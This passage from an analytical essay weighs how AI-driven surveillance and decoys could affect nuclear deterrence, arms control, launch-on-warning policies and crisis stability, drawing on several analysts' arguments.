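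Pimpale lists other options for the lagging state and doubts that they would be enough. The state can enlarge its arsenal, but at a worsening cost-exchange ratio. It can disrupt the leader's supply chain, poison its data or sabotage the training of its models, but only before the lead becomes overwhelming. It can also propose a treaty, but in Pimpale's view the leader has little reason to sign. This last objection seems too strong, because the leader also loses if its rival responds to a hopeless military position by putting its missiles on hair-trigger alert.

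#### Sudden or decisive

Winter-Levy thinks the outcome depends on how fast AI progress turns into a military advantage and how fast the threatened state adapts. It also matters whether the threatened state can see the advantage coming. If a rival launches hundreds of satellites, fills a strait with sensors or builds thousands of interceptors, everybody will notice and have years to respond. But if it finds a much better way to analyze data it already collects, outsiders may notice nothing.

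An AI lead is therefore unlikely to be both sudden and decisive. The projects that Pimpale describes would add much new capability, but other states could watch them being built. Better software could arrive suddenly, but it would have to rely on existing sensors, which lose moving vehicles and can't see into tunnels. In the worst case, a state openly builds satellites for ordinary military purposes, and new software later makes them far more capable. The United States is already building large radar constellations, so this could happen without anyone planning a first strike.

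Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang consider a much larger jump in AI capability. As Lonergan describes their view, a great power's progress toward superintelligence, or AI far more capable than people, could create an opportunity for a disarming preventive strike. They argue that great powers can avoid dangerous instability only through "mutually assured AI malfunction", a standoff in which each could sabotage the other's most threatening AI projects.

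The best argument for forecasts of nuclear instability is that the weaknesses of today's sensors prove little about what a superintelligence could do. It might detect submarines in ways nobody has imagined, and design the equipment faster than a rival's defense ministry could order new decoys. The field tests and historical cases in the earlier sections cannot rule this out. Lalwani accepts that such rapid progress could change the calculation and urges governments to prepare for it.

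A superintelligence would still need data that distinguish a launcher from its lookalikes, and it couldn't photograph covers that have never left a warehouse. Somebody would have to build and place any new sensors. Armed forces would have to integrate the system and rehearse a vast operation without alerting the rival, and leaders would have to trust a machine whose reasoning they couldn't follow. Winter-Levy expects these political and institutional delays to outlast the technical ones, but thinks their length can't be known.

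The proposed remedy has its own risks. Lonergan doubts that states could tell when a rival was about to cross the threshold, since progress is hard to observe and no clear point marks the crossing. Pimpale warns that direct attacks on data centers or researchers would probably start wars. Reliable concealment would make such attacks less tempting, because a state that is sure its submarines and launchers can retaliate has less reason to bomb a rival's computers.

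### How successful deception can destabilize

Better decoys don't always make nuclear war less likely. Planners who can't count a rival's weapons tend to assume the worst. Suppose a state has 100 launchers and 400 good decoys, and its rival wants 12 warheads for each possible target. The rival will seek 6,000 warheads to cover all 500 targets, instead of 1,200 to cover the launchers alone. The first state sees an enemy with 6,000 warheads, concludes that it is preparing a first strike, and builds more launchers and decoys.

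Arms control is the usual way out of such a spiral, and Fetter and Sankaran expect better satellites to make it easier to count weapons and check compliance. But treaty inspectors use the same images as military targeters, so a launcher that a targeting system mistakes for a freight truck will also fool the inspectors. The MX plan dealt with this by putting inspection doors in its shelters, but hidden trucks would probably require inspections at factories and garrisons, where each side could count launchers without learning where they go.

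Lieber and Press add that reductions can themselves be dangerous, because they leave fewer targets for an attacker with improving sensors and conventional weapons to destroy. Reductions are also hard to negotiate, because a state that can safely reduce its forces because they are well hidden will find it hard to prove that it has done so, while a state whose forces are easy to count may not feel safe enough to reduce them.

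False confidence is a danger for both sides. A hider that trusts decoys its enemy has learned to recognize may leave its forces in garrison too long. For the seeker, the danger is greatest when deception works so well that nobody suspects it. Suppose a state hides 20 of its 100 launchers and its rival believes only 80 exist. The rival finds all 80, concludes that it can disarm the state and attacks. The 20 hidden launchers then retaliate, but they could not deter the attack because the rival did not know they existed. An error of this size is plausible, since estimates of Iran's missile stock before the 2026 war ranged from 2,500 to about 6,000.

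The hider therefore needs to show its rival that it has effective countermeasures without revealing how they work. Lonergan notes that secrecy makes military AI especially difficult to demonstrate to an opponent, and a state can hardly show a decoy without giving the opponent data to train its software on. It could instead hold exercises in which outsiders can see that many trucks have left the garrisons, but not which of them are real.

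Protective measures can also look like preparations for an attack. Kallenborn imagines a Russian official wondering whether the United States has sent out its bombers because it fears a strike or because it is about to launch one. An adversary could have the same doubt about a state that sends launchers into the woods, silences their radios and sets out decoys. Winter-Levy also worries about accidents, because trucks that drive faster crash more often, crews that communicate less are harder to stop, and a state that fears for its command system may let lower-ranking officers launch without further orders.

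#### Fear without real vulnerability

Horowitz argues that the effect of AI on nuclear stability depends mainly on how confident states are that they can retaliate. A confident state has little to gain from risky uses of AI, but one that fears losing its forces may automate its warning system, put nuclear weapons on uncrewed vehicles or decide to launch as soon as its sensors indicate an attack. Horowitz thinks North Korea and perhaps Pakistan might be more tempted than the United States to take such steps.

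In 1983, the Soviet early-warning system falsely reported incoming American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that the system had malfunctioned. With a more impressive AI system, the next officer might believe the false alarm, or a government might decide that it needs fewer officers.

If Horowitz is right, a state can benefit from its rival's good decoys, since they give the rival less reason to automate. The theory is plausible but largely untested, and Horowitz admits that there is little evidence yet on how militaries will use AI in nuclear systems. Russia fits the theory awkwardly because it has pursued Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone, despite having one of the two largest nuclear arsenals. Horowitz suggests that Russia relies more heavily on nuclear weapons because its conventional forces are weaker than America's. If so, confidence in retaliation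 is not the only thing that affects whether a state automates.

Horowitz also gives reasons for optimism. Armed forces want their weapons to work and dislike giving up control of them, and the American and Chinese presidents agreed in November 2024 that humans should control nuclear weapons. But according to the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, states still haven't agreed on what such promises to keep a "human in the loop" mean, and there is no way to hold states to them. An officer with 30 seconds to confirm a computer's warning is in the loop but might be a weak safeguard.

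Pimpale expects states that merely believe in a coming AI advantage to enlarge their arsenals, shorten decision times, threaten one another's satellites and target one another's AI and chip industries. These reactions can do harm long before anyone is actually vulnerable. Suppose relying on launch on warning brings a 1 in 1,000 chance of a mistaken launch each year, or about 2% over 20 years. If the chance of a disarming attack over the same period were lower than 2%, relying on launch on warning would be more dangerous than the threat it was meant to counter. Exaggerated claims about AI and transparent oceans could therefore cause some of the instability that forecasters predict.

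### Large arsenals, small arsenals and the timing of an attack

The danger varies greatly with the size of the force and with where it is when the attack comes.

| Situation | Many weapons, large territory | Few weapons, small territory |
|---|---|---|
| Surprise attack on forces in garrison | Submarines at sea and launchers on patrol survive | The state could lose nearly everything |
| Crisis, forces just leaving garrison | A short window, hard to exploit everywhere at once | A short window that might be enough |
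| Crisis, forces already dispersed | Very hard to disarm | Depends on terrain, decoys and air defenses |
| Long conventional war | Gradual losses that leaders might mistake for a disarming attack | Most of the force could be lost without any nuclear attack |

Britain and France have small arsenals but don't fit the right-hand column, because a single quiet submarine in the open ocean protects either country better than dozens of launchers would protect North Korea.

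Since decoys can't protect launchers in garrison, a state's safety from a surprise attack depends on the launchers it always keeps on patrol. In such an attack, a state with 100 launchers and ten on patrol is in much the same position as a state with only ten, all on patrol. A state can keep more launchers on patrol, but regular patrols cost money, increase the risk of accidents and show an adversary how its crews hide them.

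An attacker seldom has its best opportunity and its strongest motive at the same time. The launchers are in garrison in peacetime, when there is little reason to start a nuclear war. In a deep crisis there may be a reason, but most of the launchers have probably dispersed by then. The exception is the hours when they are leaving garrison, which Fetter and Sankaran warn about. A state that disperses its launchers early, routinely and in small groups gives its rival no clear signal that its chance to strike them is about to disappear.

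A conventional war could avoid this mismatch. Lin quotes the scholar James Johnson, who argues that AI could help a military hunt nuclear forces "without the need to deploy nuclear weapons". Leaders would not have to risk everything on a single attack, and the attacker could correct its mistakes, as the United States and Israel did in Iran. The attacker might not intend to hit nuclear forces at all. Fetter and Sankaran point out that some of China's regional missiles can carry either nuclear or conventional warheads. If the United States attacked those missiles in a war over Taiwan, Chinese leaders might think that a disarming strike had begun. Good decoys would slow the losses, but they could also lead the attacker to hit more sites, which would look even more like a disarming campaign.

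### Conditional forecasts and signs to watch

The likely outcome depends on how fast AI advances, whether rivals can anticipate those advances and how they respond, so none of this supports a single forecast.

| If... | then probably... | Signs to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| AI advances steadily and the major powers keep adapting | A disarming strike on a major power's dispersed forces remains a gamble that few leaders would take, but arms racing continues | More launchers and submarines on patrol, more decoys in exercises, growing warhead stocks |
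| One state gains cheap, persistent surveillance years before its rivals | Small land-based forces become vulnerable first, and larger powers rely more on submarines and launch on warning | Satellites that can follow a truck for hours instead of minutes, rapidly falling satellite costs, large numbers of interceptors in orbit |
| The breakthrough is in software that analyzes existing data | A dangerous window could open with almost no public warning | Launchers destroyed before they fire in conventional wars, sudden unexplained changes in how nuclear forces move or communicate |
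| States lose confidence in their hidden forces, rightly or wrongly | Accidental or early use becomes a greater danger than a planned disarming strike | New launch-on-warning policies, launch authority passed to lower ranks, automated retaliation, tests of anti-satellite weapons |
| States combine concealment with agreed counts and reliable communication | Deception mostly helps stability | Inspections at factories and garrisons, advance notice of exercises, working crisis hotlines |

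Horowitz proposes an agreement on incidents involving autonomous military systems, modeled on the Cold War agreement between the American and Soviet navies on incidents at sea. It would help in nearly all these cases, and neither side would have to reveal what it can find or how it hides. Without waiting for their rivals, governments could also check their nuclear systems for weaknesses that advanced AI could exploit and involve AI specialists in nuclear planning, as Lalwani suggests.

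Several of the signs are ambiguous. A state may build more decoys because it is afraid or because it has found a cheap way to feel safe, and a new constellation of radar satellites may be meant for tracking tanks rather than missile launchers. How long a searching force can follow one vehicle through ordinary traffic is more informative, because it limits the force's ability both to find launchers and to hit them, but governments rarely publish it. The best public substitute is the share of mobile launchers that an attacker destroys before they fire and reveal their positions.
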